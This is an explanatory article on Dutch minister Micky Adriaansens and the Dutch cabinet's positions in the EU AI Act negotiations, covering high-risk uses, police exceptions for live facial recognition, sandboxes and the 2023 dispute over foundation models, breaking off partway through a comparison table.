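# Micky Adriaansens and the Dutch government position in the EU AI Act negotiations

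## Who spoke for the Netherlands and how the law was negotiated

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, and places separate duties on the companies behind the most general AI models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it three years later. Micky Adriaansens was the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy for more than two of those years, and she signed much of what the Dutch government wrote to its parliament about the negotiations.

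The Netherlands supported the AI Act but wanted changes to its list of high-risk uses, its rules on police powers and the room it left for innovation. From 2023 its requests also covered foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. In November of that year France, Germany and Italy proposed that the developers of such models regulate themselves, and the Dutch cabinet had to take a position. That position is hard to establish because several ministers shared responsibility for the law and the decisive talks took place behind closed doors.

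### A file with several ministers

Adriaansens belongs to the VVD, the liberal-conservative party of Mark Rutte, then prime minister. She took office on 10 January 2022, according to her official Dutch government curriculum vitae (2022). Before that she ran the consultancy Twynstra Gudde and sat in the Senate (Eerste Kamer). She left when the next cabinet was sworn in on 2 July 2024, a date given in the references of Wikiwand's *Micky Adriaansens*. The Commission's proposal was almost nine months old when she arrived, and the previous cabinet had already sent parliament its initial assessment on 31 May 2021, according to a letter on file at the Eerste Kamer.

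Her closest partner on the file was Alexandra van Huffelen, State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation, a junior minister at the Interior Ministry. Kabinetsformatie 2023 (2021) lists Economic Affairs as a VVD post and digitalisation as a post for D66, a progressive liberal party. Responsibility for the AI Act was therefore split between two coalition parties as well as two ministries. The justice ministers were also involved. The Minister of Justice and Security was responsible for the police, and the Minister for Legal Protection, Franc Weerwind, dealt with privacy. Weerwind appears alongside Van Huffelen in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2022), the record of a debate on personal data in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

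Two debates show how the ministers divided the work. In a Tweede Kamer committee on 30 November 2022, Adriaansens took most of the technical questions on the AI Act. She answered one about the supervision of law enforcement on behalf of the Minister of Justice and Security, and left the law's consequences for ordinary people to Van Huffelen, adding that the two of them worked on this together. In the second debate, on 30 May 2023, Adriaansens told members that she and Van Huffelen had split the subjects along their portfolios as far as possible (Tweede Kamer, *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, 2023). She then spoke about foundation models, innovation, copyright and AI's energy use, while Van Huffelen spoke about biometric data and public bodies' duty to register the high-risk systems they use.

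The two did not keep strictly to this split. Three days after that debate, Van Huffelen alone answered written questions about the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In those answers, also in a paper titled *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (2023), she set out the cabinet's line on general-purpose AI in the AI Act as well. So a 2023 statement on foundation models does not necessarily come from Adriaansens, even though she handled the subject in committee.

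The cabinet fell in July 2023 after a dispute over asylum policy, according to the profile of the next prime minister in Metropoolregio Amsterdam's *Bijlage 3a Profielen bewindspersonen kabinet Schoof G40* (2024). Adriaansens and her colleagues then became caretakers, ministers who run current business until a successor cabinet takes over. They remained so for about a year, which covered nearly the whole final phase of the AI Act negotiations. The election of 22 November 2023 came during the dispute over foundation models. The day before, Adriaansens sent the house her agenda for the December meeting of EU ministers, as a list of questions from the Tweede Kamer committee for digital affairs confirms. There is little sign that caretaker status made the cabinet more reticent about its aims. In October 2023 it was still telling the house in detail which exceptions for the police it wanted to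 narrow.

### From proposal to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The member states agree on a common text, the general approach |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the three institutions reach a political agreement |
| 2 February 2024 | Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, approves the final text |
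| May 2024 | The Council of member states adopts the law |

A single government has the most influence before the Council agrees on its general approach. During that period, officials from all the member states go through the proposal in a working group in Brussels, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency writes successive compromise drafts. A state that wants a new clause can propose it in the working group and look for allies. The Czech presidency brought the resulting text to the ministers on 6 December 2022, and they accepted it unanimously. Adriaansens and van Huffelen (2022) reported this to the house two weeks later in *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*.

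The agreed text then became the Council's mandate for the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Council, Parliament and Commission, in which only the presidency speaks for the member states. Sweden held the presidency until the end of June 2023, followed by Spain. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) described the effect of such a mandate on 26 May 2023 in *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, when discussing the Data Act, another digital law that had reached this stage earlier. They wrote that individual states had less room because the Council's agreement authorised the presidency to negotiate for all of them.

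Adriaansens gave an example in the debate four days later, when a member asked whether she could support the European Parliament's definitions in one chapter of the Data Act. She replied that in substance she could, since they would make the law more durable, but the presidency now held the mandate and she could only express support where an opportunity arose. A minister cannot simply accept Parliament's wording at this stage, because her country has already signed up to a different text. The same rule applied to the AI Act. The Netherlands relied on the Swedish or Spanish presidency to defend the points it had won in the general approach, and needed Parliament to share its position on those it had lost.

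The Council did not need unanimity to pass the AI Act. Under the EU treaties, 15 of the 27 states suffice if they represent 65 percent of the population. Blocking a law normally takes at least four states with more than 35 percent between them. France, Germany and Italy have close to half of the EU's population, so together they needed one more government to block the Act. The Netherlands has about 4 percent, so a Dutch paper could not have the same influence by itself.

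The Netherlands still had some influence, because the presidency has to keep the member states behind it and consults them when it wants to depart from its mandate. In written answers of 20 October 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (2023), the cabinet promised to study any new proposals from Spain, the Commission or other member states and to work with those whose ideas matched its own. It had also passed on to the Spanish presidency the house's request for watermarks on AI-generated content that draws on copyrighted sources.

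Once the negotiators have a deal, the ambassadors in Coreper vote on the compromise text as a whole, so a government can no longer support only the parts it likes. The Dutch cabinet had to decide whether to support the whole text in February 2024. The formal votes in Parliament and Council followed in the spring.

### What the ministers told parliament

Most of the evidence for the Dutch position comes from papers around the Telecom Council, the meeting of EU ministers for digital affairs. Nearly all of them carry the title of their file, *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* ("Council for Transport, Telecommunications and Energy"), so readers can tell them apart only by date and number.

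The meeting of 6 December 2022 shows how such papers came about. On 9 November the Tweede Kamer's committee for digital affairs asked Adriaansens and Van Huffelen for a full explanation of the proposed compromise (*Verzoek om toelichting op de AI Act*, 2022). On 14 November officials gave Adriaansens a finished letter with a two-page memo (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Oplegnota Geannoteerde Agenda Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, 2022) and advised her to sign. The letter went to the Tweede Kamer on 23 November. Adriaansens was due to meet Van Huffelen and the Minister for Legal Protection on 28 November to prepare for the committee debate on 30 November. The ministers' report on the Council followed on 21 December.

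The letter of 23 November was an annotated agenda, in which ministers tell the house before a Council meeting what will be discussed and what the Netherlands will argue. It is the best source for Dutch aims but a poor one for Adriaansens's own views, since officials drafted it and she signed it on Van Huffelen's behalf too. Some of its claims are also hard for anyone outside the negotiations to check. In *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, Adriaansens (2022) told the house that the general approach included most of the Dutch wishes, several of them at Dutch request. That may well be right, but she was assessing her own success as a negotiator.

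Reports written after a meeting give less detail. The one on December 2022 attributes every Dutch statement to "the Netherlands", and its passage on the AI Act refers to the other governments as "some member states" or "a few member states". *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (Van Huffelen and Adriaansens, 2023), the report on the informal Council in León in October 2023, gives even less. It lists the countries whose ministers Van Huffelen met on the sidelines, including France and Germany, but not what they discussed. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens sent the report on 21 November 2023, during the dispute in Brussels over foundation models, but did not mention the dispute.

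Written answers go into more detail. Party groups send in questions, and the reply comes under the heading "Answer of the cabinet", so again no sentence can be attributed to one minister. Only the committee debates, which the house publishes as edited transcripts, show who said what. They are less reliable in another way, because ministers speak from notes and under time pressure. On 30 May 2023 Adriaansens said that the trilogue on the AI Act had "just started" and would normally take a year or a year and a half. Her own letter of four days earlier had described the situation correctly. Parliament had no position yet, and talks could not begin without one. Van Huffelen, at the same debate, expected a quicker result, and the agreement came within seven months.

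None of these papers shows what happened in the trilogue itself. In the answers of 20 October 2023, the cabinet declined four times to discuss negotiating positions because they were not public. It gave this reply both when the VVD asked how other states regarded the classification of recommendation algorithms and when it asked how the Dutch view of general-purpose AI compared with that of France and Germany. The PVV, a right-wing populist party, asked which parts of a German discussion paper from September the cabinet agreed with. The cabinet said it knew the paper but would not comment on it. The PVV members had already complained that they could not check whether Dutch efforts were heading in a good direction, because the agenda did not state the Dutch position clearly.

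The cabinet was more secretive about other governments' positions than about its own. It refused to discuss the German paper, then explained its own preferences on foundation models over several paragraphs. But the house could not learn how hard the Netherlands pressed each point, which governments backed it, or what it was ready to give up in return. A year earlier, according to the memo of 14 November 2022, members had asked for an overview of where the other states stood on the main Dutch points. The agenda they received nine days later has no such overview in its pages on the AI Act. A Dutch preference that appears in the final law is therefore weak evidence of Dutch influence, since Parliament or a larger state may have wanted the same thing.

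### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The negotiators argued at length over who should carry which duty, and a chatbot can illustrate the main terms they used. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. This program is the *model*, and the chatbot, the product that makes it usable, is the *system*. The company that develops the chatbot and puts it on the market is the system's *provider*. The model also has a provider, which may be a different company. An employer who uses the chatbot at work is a *deployer*, or "user" in the negotiating texts.

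The AI Act imposes few requirements if the employer uses the chatbot to draft a newsletter. Using the same software to rank job applicants is a *high-risk use*, which is subject to requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

In October 2023 the cabinet explained how the Council's and Parliament's drafts of the AI Act differed on who must meet the high-risk requirements when an employer uses a chatbot that wasn't built for hiring. Under the Council's text, an employer who used a general chatbot to rank applicants changed its purpose and so became a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider had to supply the necessary information, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. Under Parliament's text, only someone who substantially altered the system became a provider. An employer who used the chatbot without altering it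 would have escaped the rules for that use, and the cabinet wanted the final law to close this gap.

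## Dutch demands on high-risk uses, police powers and innovation

Adriaansens took over a position that the previous cabinet had worked out. On 31 May 2021, Kaag, then foreign minister, sent parliament the cabinet's first assessment of the Commission's proposal in *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (Kaag, 2021). The cabinet welcomed the proposal and agreed that high-risk systems needed stricter rules. But it thought the definition of AI was so wide that the law could cover every algorithmic information system, which could mean a heavy administrative burden. The cabinet also found it unclear when a public body that develops software for its own use counts as a provider.

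Adriaansens's predecessor, Stef Blok, held the same position. In an agenda he sent to the Tweede Kamer on 30 September 2021, he sided with the member states that found the description of high-risk uses unclear and too broad. He also wanted to keep paperwork light, especially for small firms.

The cabinet's position on police powers dates from the same autumn. Two European privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had called for a ban on all automated recognition of faces and other human features in public spaces. Blok and two other ministers rejected this in a letter to the Tweede Kamer of 18 October 2021. They shared the privacy bodies' concerns, but argued that fundamental rights law nearly always allows competing interests to be weighed. Absolute bans, such as the one on torture, are rare. The ministers preferred the principle of "no,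 unless", under which a national legislature may depart from a narrowly worded ban if that is necessary and proportionate and no milder means will do. The cabinet still followed this principle in 2023, when it asked for narrow exceptions to some of the bans that the European Parliament proposed.

### The general approach of December 2022

By November 2022 the cabinet was content with the Council's narrower definition of AI. Adriaansens wrote to the Tweede Kamer on 23 November that it covered a sufficiently broad range of applications. The list of high-risk uses included systems that decide whether people are entitled to benefits. This was sensitive in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

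The letter credited four additions to Dutch requests:

- Public bodies had to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database.
- People and organisations could complain to a supervisor about a suspected breach.
- The mandatory risk analysis for high-risk systems had to cover fundamental rights.
- Supervisors and lawmakers would learn more from regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which companies work out how the rules apply to a new system.

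When the ministers adopted the text on 6 December, the Netherlands said it was satisfied with how the text dealt with Dutch concerns and asked the Council to hold on to these four points in the talks with Parliament. According to the report to the Tweede Kamer of 21 December 2022, number 1001 in the file, the Council had not adopted a Dutch proposal for a duty to notify citizens about high-risk systems.

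The house also objected that the Council's text exempted law enforcement from the duty to register high-risk systems. In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022), the D66 member Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled a motion to scrap the exemptions and publish all of the government's high-risk systems. She then held the motion over, so the house did not vote on it. In the Tweede Kamer debate on 30 May 2023, Van Huffelen partly agreed with her. She wanted to keep a small exception for cases in which registration would harm an investigation, and suggested that the police could disclose some systems afterwards. Article 49 of the AI Act requires police forces to register their systems, but in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

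### Live biometric identification

Live, or "real-time", biometric identification software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database and finds matches almost at once. Parliament wanted to ban police use of it in public spaces altogether. The Council proposed a ban with exceptions, which each member state would have to set out in its own law. Police would in principle need prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

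The cabinet agreed with the Council that there should be exceptions but found some of them too wide. Adriaansens said so only in general terms in her letter of 6 October 2023 to the Tweede Kamer (number 1034 in the file), which is the fullest statement of the Dutch position in the trilogue. D66 asked for specifics, and the cabinet named three changes in its answers of 20 October to the Tweede Kamer. The table compares them with Article 5 of the AI Act.

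| Exception in the Council's text | Dutch request | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted searches for possible victims of crime | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| A specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure, life, health or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | Require a threat to life to be imminent; delete "health" | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack |
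| Suspects of offences on the European arrest warrant list that carry at least three years in prison, or of other offences that carry at least five | Delete the "other offences" | Suspects of offences on a list in Annex II that carry at least four years |

The cabinet explained the last request with an example. Member states largely set their own penalties, so a future government could make a particular sexual orientation a crime punishable by five years in prison. The clause on other offences would then give its police a legal ground to use live facial recognition to look for gay people in a crowd. The police would have no such ground under the arrest warrant list alone, because the list is part of EU law and no single government can add an offence to it.

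Such a criminal law would violate fundamental rights that bind every member state, so the Dutch change would matter mainly if those protections had already failed. Still, the cabinet had found a real drafting flaw, because the clause let a national parliament widen an exception to a European ban simply by raising the sentence for a crime.

All three changes would move the text back towards the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required an imminent threat, did not mention health and had no clause on other offences. The Netherlands had still voted for the wider exceptions in December 2022. It eventually got all three changes, and critical infrastructure was also removed from the list. Parliament's negotiators, who had wanted no exceptions at all, also had strong reason to press for these cuts.

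### Predictive policing

Parliament also wanted to ban systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence or reoffend, based on a profile, personality traits, location or past behaviour. The proposed ban covered administrative offences as well as crimes. This helps explain why the letter of 6 October 2023 warned of problems for taxation and social security as well as for the police.

In its answers of 20 October to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet acknowledged the risks to human rights but opposed a full ban. It argued that public bodies could use risk assessments fairly with enough safeguards, and that the assessments were very valuable to their work. It wanted to classify all of these systems as high-risk instead, and pointed out that this would make the category much larger than in the Council's text. D66, the party of the minister responsible for digitalisation, had asked the cabinet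 to support Parliament's ban.

The negotiators compromised. Article 5 bans predictions of criminal behaviour based solely on profiling or personality traits, and Annex III classifies other police assessments of the risk that someone will offend as high-risk. The ban does not cover administrative offences, which suited the cabinet. But the high-risk category is also narrower than the cabinet had proposed, because the Act's recitals exclude systems used in the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category.

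Biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features, had a similar outcome. Parliament wanted a ban, while the cabinet preferred to classify it as high-risk and wanted a few narrowly defined exceptions to any ban. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work. It treats other categorisation by sensitive characteristics as high-risk.

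### Notice, complaints and impact assessments

Notice to citizens is the clearest case of a Dutch demand that the Tweede Kamer had backed with a motion. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) asked the government to ensure that people always receive a decision in understandable form, together with the data behind it, so that they can check whether the data are correct. The house adopted the motion after the cabinet had announced that it would accept the Council's text, too late to change the general approach. The cabinet told the house on 20 October 2023 that it had been pressing for notice even before the motion.

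The cabinet's own proposal in the Council covered only public bodies. Parliament's version also covered private companies and added a right to an explanation. The cabinet kept asking for a compromise, and the result came closer to Parliament's version. Article 26 requires public and private deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Separate rules apply to law enforcement. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of many such decisions if the consequences for them are serious. Leijten got the notice but not the means of checking she had asked for, because neither article requires deployers to list the data they used.

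The cabinet had helped to secure the right to complain to a supervisor, but it was less enthusiastic about two other rights that Parliament proposed. One would have let people go to court over how the supervisor handled a complaint. In the letter to the Tweede Kamer of 6 October, the cabinet objected that this could greatly burden supervisors. Article 85 contains only the right to complain.

The other disagreement concerned human rights impact assessments. Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked in a motion for a mandatory assessment before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The cabinet reported success because the Council had strengthened the risk analysis by providers. Parliament's position was closer to the motion, since it wanted the organisations that use the systems to make an assessment too. The cabinet criticised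 this because it feared duplicate work and argued that users cannot judge risks that arise in a system's design or training. It proposed that users examine only "residual risks" that come from the specific use and that the provider could not have identified. Article 27 now requires an assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers. They may rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's, but the article does not use the Dutch wording on residual risks.

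### Recommender algorithms and watermarks

Two more demands came from motions by Rajkowski (VVD) and Dekker-Abdulaziz. The first asked the government to work towards a European ban on "disruptive" recommender algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees next. On 2 October 2023, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that, in line with the motion, it had offered the Council presidency its support for Parliament's position. Parliament, however, wanted only high-risk status for the recommender systems of the largest platforms, which would have kept them legal under stricter conditions. That proposal also failed, and Annex III does not mention recommender systems.

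The other motion asked for mandatory watermarks on AI-generated text and images that draw on copyrighted sources. The Commission's proposal required users of deepfake technology to disclose that their material was artificial, and the cabinet supported this. D66 objected that this disclosure was not equivalent to a watermark, because the next person to share the material could leave it out. The cabinet replied on 20 October that discussions were continuing and that protecting copyright was not the main purpose of the AI Act.

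On this subject, the law went further than the motion in one respect. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect, as far as technically feasible, whether or not the system learned from copyrighted work. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The marking shows that AI made the content, but not whose work the system drew on, which a writer or filmmaker might most want to know.

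### Several supervisors

In an earlier motion by Leijten and Rajkowski, the house had asked for national supervision of algorithms. The cabinet wanted each country to be free to divide this work among several authorities. In its answers to the Tweede Kamer of 20 October 2023, it explained that a supervisor needs to know the field as well as the technology. For example, judging a system that decides which hospital patients need care first takes different knowledge from judging one that supports a court. D66 asked whether the authorities would end up shifting responsibility to each other. The cabinet said that it had set up consultations among the digital supervisors to coordinate their work, and that the details would have to wait for the final text.

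The Council's position already allowed several supervisors, while Parliament wanted each country to have a single national supervisory authority. Article 70 follows the Council's position. Each country must have at least one market surveillance authority, may have more, and must name one as the point of contact.

### Sandboxes and help for small firms

The cabinet's main answer to worries about innovation was the regulatory sandbox. Under Article 57, a company agrees a plan with the supervisor for a system it has not yet put on the market. It then develops and tests the system for a limited time, while the supervisor points out risks and explains what the law requires. At the end, the company receives a report it can use to show that it complies. The law still applies during the trial, and the company remains liable for any damage it causes. But if it follows the plan and the supervisor's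 guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaches of the Act.

Small firms needed more basic help with understanding how the law would apply to them. On 22 September 2022, officials discussed the proposal with a panel of small-business representatives, AI consultants and investors. A presentation on the law raised so many questions that the panel never reached the ones officials had prepared, according to the account Adriaansens sent to the Tweede Kamer two months later. Participants wanted to know what the law would mean for them, and the officials concluded that the main burden for small firms would be working out their own role and their product's risk category. Clear guidance would probably help more companies than a sandbox, which can take only a limited number.

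In its answers to the Tweede Kamer of 2 October 2023, the cabinet acknowledged that small providers often find it harder than large ones to comply, and announced practical guides from the EU and the Netherlands. On 1 December it told the Tweede Kamer that it was already preparing sandboxes and would try to limit the costs for small businesses. It also mentioned digital innovation hubs, which advise companies, and test facilities, where companies can try out a system before selling it. The hubs and facilities came from the Commission, which had presented them with its proposal, and the cabinet's assessment of May 2021 describes them in much the same words.

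The specifically Dutch contribution, the learning effect, is in the final Act, where Article 57 lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of a sandbox. The Act also gives small firms priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge, and requires authorities to offer them training and a channel for questions. Very small companies may use a simpler quality management system.

Van Weerdenburg of the PVV was not satisfied with any of this. In the Tweede Kamer committee debate on 30 May 2023, she asked how the ministers would prevent Europe from holding back innovation, and noted that Google had not dared to release its chatbot Bard in the EU. Adriaansens replied that she strongly favoured a balance. She said the law should increase trust in AI and so encourage its use, and that the Netherlands had argued for sandboxes to keep its opportunities open.

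Van Weerdenburg then agreed that rules should depend on how someone uses a system, but said that Parliament was preparing to treat all generative AI as high-risk whatever its use. She asked what the minister herself wanted. Adriaansens answered that this was mainly about foundation models, that their risks were real and that the cabinet supported the proposals, as long as they left enough room for innovation. Van Weerdenburg asked what guarding the balance meant: "Is this a yes or a no?" Adriaansens repeated that the Netherlands supported rules for foundation models, but said that the balance was not yet fully settled.

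So Adriaansens did tell Van Weerdenburg that she supported rules of some kind. Van Weerdenburg had overstated her case, since Parliament was proposing separate duties for foundation models and not high-risk status for all generative AI. Adriaansens neither corrected her nor answered her objection. Van Weerdenburg was asking which systems the law should cover, and a sandbox only helps companies comply with rules that already apply to them. Adriaansens named no duty that she would reject or change for the sake of innovation, so the house could not predict from the word "balance" what she would support in Brussels.

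Outside the negotiations, the cabinet published a government-wide vision on generative AI in January 2024 that also covered the government's own use of the technology. Adriaansens's ministry had already committed €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model.

Later cabinets were responsible for implementing the AI Act. In November 2024 two regulators, the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, advised the Schoof cabinet to build on existing sectoral supervision where possible. In 2025 they proposed a design for a Dutch sandbox. In 2026 a set of EU amendments known as the "Omnibus AI" postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027 and gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to open a sandbox. Adriaansens, who had left office two years earlier, had no part in the Dutch position on these changes.

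## The rival positions on foundation models in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no requirements for general-purpose AI (GPAI), AI that people can use for many tasks. The Council and Parliament each added their own, and timing may partly explain why these differed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member states agreed on their general approach. Parliament had another six months to react. In her letter of 6 October 2023, Adriaansens used ChatGPT as an example to show the house where the two texts differed. The Council attached duties to GPAI systems such as ChatGPT, while Parliament attached them to foundation models such as GPT-4, on which ChatGPT ran.

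### Rules for systems or rules for models

Under the Council's text, a GPAI system faced requirements if people could use it for a high-risk purpose and its provider had not ruled this out in good faith. The requirements were similar to those for high-risk systems but could not apply to GPAI systems unchanged, so the Commission would adapt them later in implementing acts, detailed rules it can adopt without reopening the law.

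In its answers to the Tweede Kamer of 20 October 2023, the cabinet explained that this two-step method left time to draft the requirements carefully. The method also kept the law to a single principle, that duties depend on what people do with AI. A provider that kept its system out of hiring and policing would not have the same duties as one that sold into those markets. The Council's text did not list the information that a GPAI provider had to give companies with high-risk products, but the Commission could do so later.

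Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for providers of foundation models. It defined these as models that are trained on broad data with a lot of computing power, produce general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Whatever the model was later used for, its provider would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data, limit energy use and document the model for companies building on it. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

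Parliament argued in the recitals to its text that a company building a product on someone else's model has no say in how the developer made the model, and usually little power to negotiate. If the law placed every duty on that company, it would answer for faults it could neither see nor repair. For the same reason, Parliament did not let GPAI providers exclude high-risk use in their terms, and required them always to assist a company that adapted their system for such a use.

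### The Spanish compromise and its opponents

In the autumn of 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed a compromise that would apply stricter rules only to "high-impact" foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. This tiered approach would spare most developers the heaviest duties but still place some obligations on the most powerful models, whatever their use.

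The talks made progress until France and Germany objected. On 10 November their representatives said they wanted the approach withdrawn, and Parliament's side ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said afterwards that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 0 or 10 percent. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, the two governments argued that the rules would harm home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed what it called a U-turn to pressure from such companies.

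Germany seems to have changed its mind. In early September it circulated an informal paper on GPAI and foundation models. On 2 October Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Berlin wanted two-tier regulation of general-purpose AI. Seven weeks later Germany signed a paper that rejected a two-tier approach for foundation models. The tiers may not be the same in both cases, but Germany was evidently still asking for some regulation in early October.

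### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Germany signed a joint paper with France and Italy, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which began to circulate on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments supported the AI Act as a whole, but argued that it regulates applications of AI and not the technology as such, because the risks lie in the applications. They could therefore accept rules for GPAI systems, supported by European technical standards, but opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

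They also argued on economic grounds that Europe needed its own AI companies to "carry our voice and values" in a global race, and that unnecessary paperwork would hold those companies back. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to play in the top league, according to The Decoder.

Instead of legal requirements, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a document that tells others how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. Developers would have to make one available for every foundation model. The paper gave examples of the contents from industry practice:

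- the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training
- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- security tests by red teams, testers who try to make a model misbehave

The codes could draw on principles from the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries were working on common rules for advanced AI, and on Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which dealt with voluntary codes.

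A governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after analysing the failures and assessing the likely impact. Reuters, in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), described the commitments as voluntary but binding on small and large companies alike.

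Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already made a similar case to the Dutch government at a round table on 23 August 2023. They argued that the risk lies mostly in how people apply AI and less in the models, which one participant compared to a hammer. They added that a failure would badly damage their finances and reputations, that existing laws already covered many harms, and that several large developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Adriaansens reported these arguments to the house in her letter of 6 October without endorsing them.

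The same letter contains a different view from lower down the supply chain. A week after the first meeting, officials spoke to four small AI developers. When choosing a language model, these companies wanted to know what data it was trained on. They also complained that the owners of closed models kept changing them behind the scenes, so results could differ from one moment to the next. One company preferred open models, for example from Dutch universities.

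### The PVV and D66

In the Tweede Kamer, the PVV argued against early regulation. Its members were alarmed by what they saw as panic over ChatGPT in some European countries, especially Italy's temporary ban, and feared that the EU would fall behind in large language models. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) replied on 2 October, in *Brief Schriftelijk Overleg beantwoording verslag Telecomraad 2 juni 2023*, that the Netherlands wanted proportionate measures that did not hinder innovation. They pointed out that any requirements would also bind non-European providers who sold in Europe.

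The PVV was not reassured, and in written questions of 13 October it asked the cabinet to follow Germany's line on general-purpose AI and foundation models. Its members wrote that it was much too early to restrict the technology by law, and that any restriction would inevitably slow innovation and leave Dutch and European citizens and companies behind the rest of the world. If Table.Media reported Germany's position correctly, following it at that point would have meant supporting some regulation. By late November, Germany's position was much closer to what the PVV wanted.

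According to the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023), the PVV member Van Weerdenburg proposed a motion on 18 October asking the government to focus on the risks of applications instead of models, seek a narrow definition of GPAI, and seek good information for companies along the supply chain. Van Huffelen advised the house to reject the motion. She said the cabinet wanted a broad definition and would look at the opportunities and risks of both foundation models and the systems that companies build on them. The two hardly differed on information, since Van Huffelen defended transparency as a way to let developers build responsibly on other companies' models.

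D66 trusted the developers less. In the committee debate of 30 May, D66's Dekker-Abdulaziz had argued that OpenAI was already breaking privacy law by collecting personal data from across the internet without telling the people concerned. She thought rules such as a duty to notify them belonged in the AI Act (Tweede Kamer transcript). When the three-country paper appeared, D66 cited Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) and asked whether the talks had reached an impasse. It wanted a promise that the Netherlands would keep to its position from the general approach, which D66 took to mean that self-regulation through codes of conduct was not enough.

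The SP asked in the same round what the cabinet thought of a new Commission compromise, which kept the tiers but, according to Taylor Wessing, weakened the rules overall. The PVV, which had just won the election, submitted no questions.

### From May to December

Adriaansens supported rules for foundation models and called their risks real. She told the house on 30 May 2023 that companies working with large models had said they needed a framework. But she said Parliament's additions were new and the cabinet still had to study them. She was positive about one of them, the requirement to develop large models as energy-efficiently as possible, though she wanted to find out what it would mean in practice. She did not say whether the duties should fall on models or systems, or how anyone would enforce them.

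The cabinet was more specific in the letter of 6 October. Adriaansens wrote that some GPAI systems, often the more complex ones, create risks in any context, for instance by helping people spread disinformation or write harmful code. The cabinet wanted the AI Act itself to contain at least one requirement for such systems, with room to adapt the details later. It also wanted providers to share essential information with everyone who builds on a GPAI system. The Council's text gave that right only to makers of high-risk products. Together with several other member states, the Netherlands had recently called for European supervision of AI systems that met certain criteria, including systemic impact.

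In its answers of 20 October, the cabinet said it preferred the Council's definition of GPAI because it was based on what people can use a system for. Parliament's definition described the technical model, and the cabinet feared that new kinds of model would soon make it outdated. The cabinet also thought that providers could meet some requirements, such as reducing risks, more effectively in a specific system, but that more transparency would help developers further down the chain without slowing innovation higher up. The VVD had said in its questions that a company that wants to use GPAI for a high-risk purpose needs information that only the provider has.

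The cabinet then listed some options for complex systems that pose risks in any context, or possibly for the models behind them. They included "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", external audits and checks by supervisors. France, Germany and Italy used almost exactly the same phrase about self-regulation in their paper four weeks later. It is unclear where the cabinet got the phrase.

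By 1 December the cabinet was firmer. The table compares its answers to the Tweede Kamer on that day with those of 20 October.

| Subject | 20 October 2023 | 1 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | Some complex GPAI systems, in any context | Foundation models can carry inherent risks |
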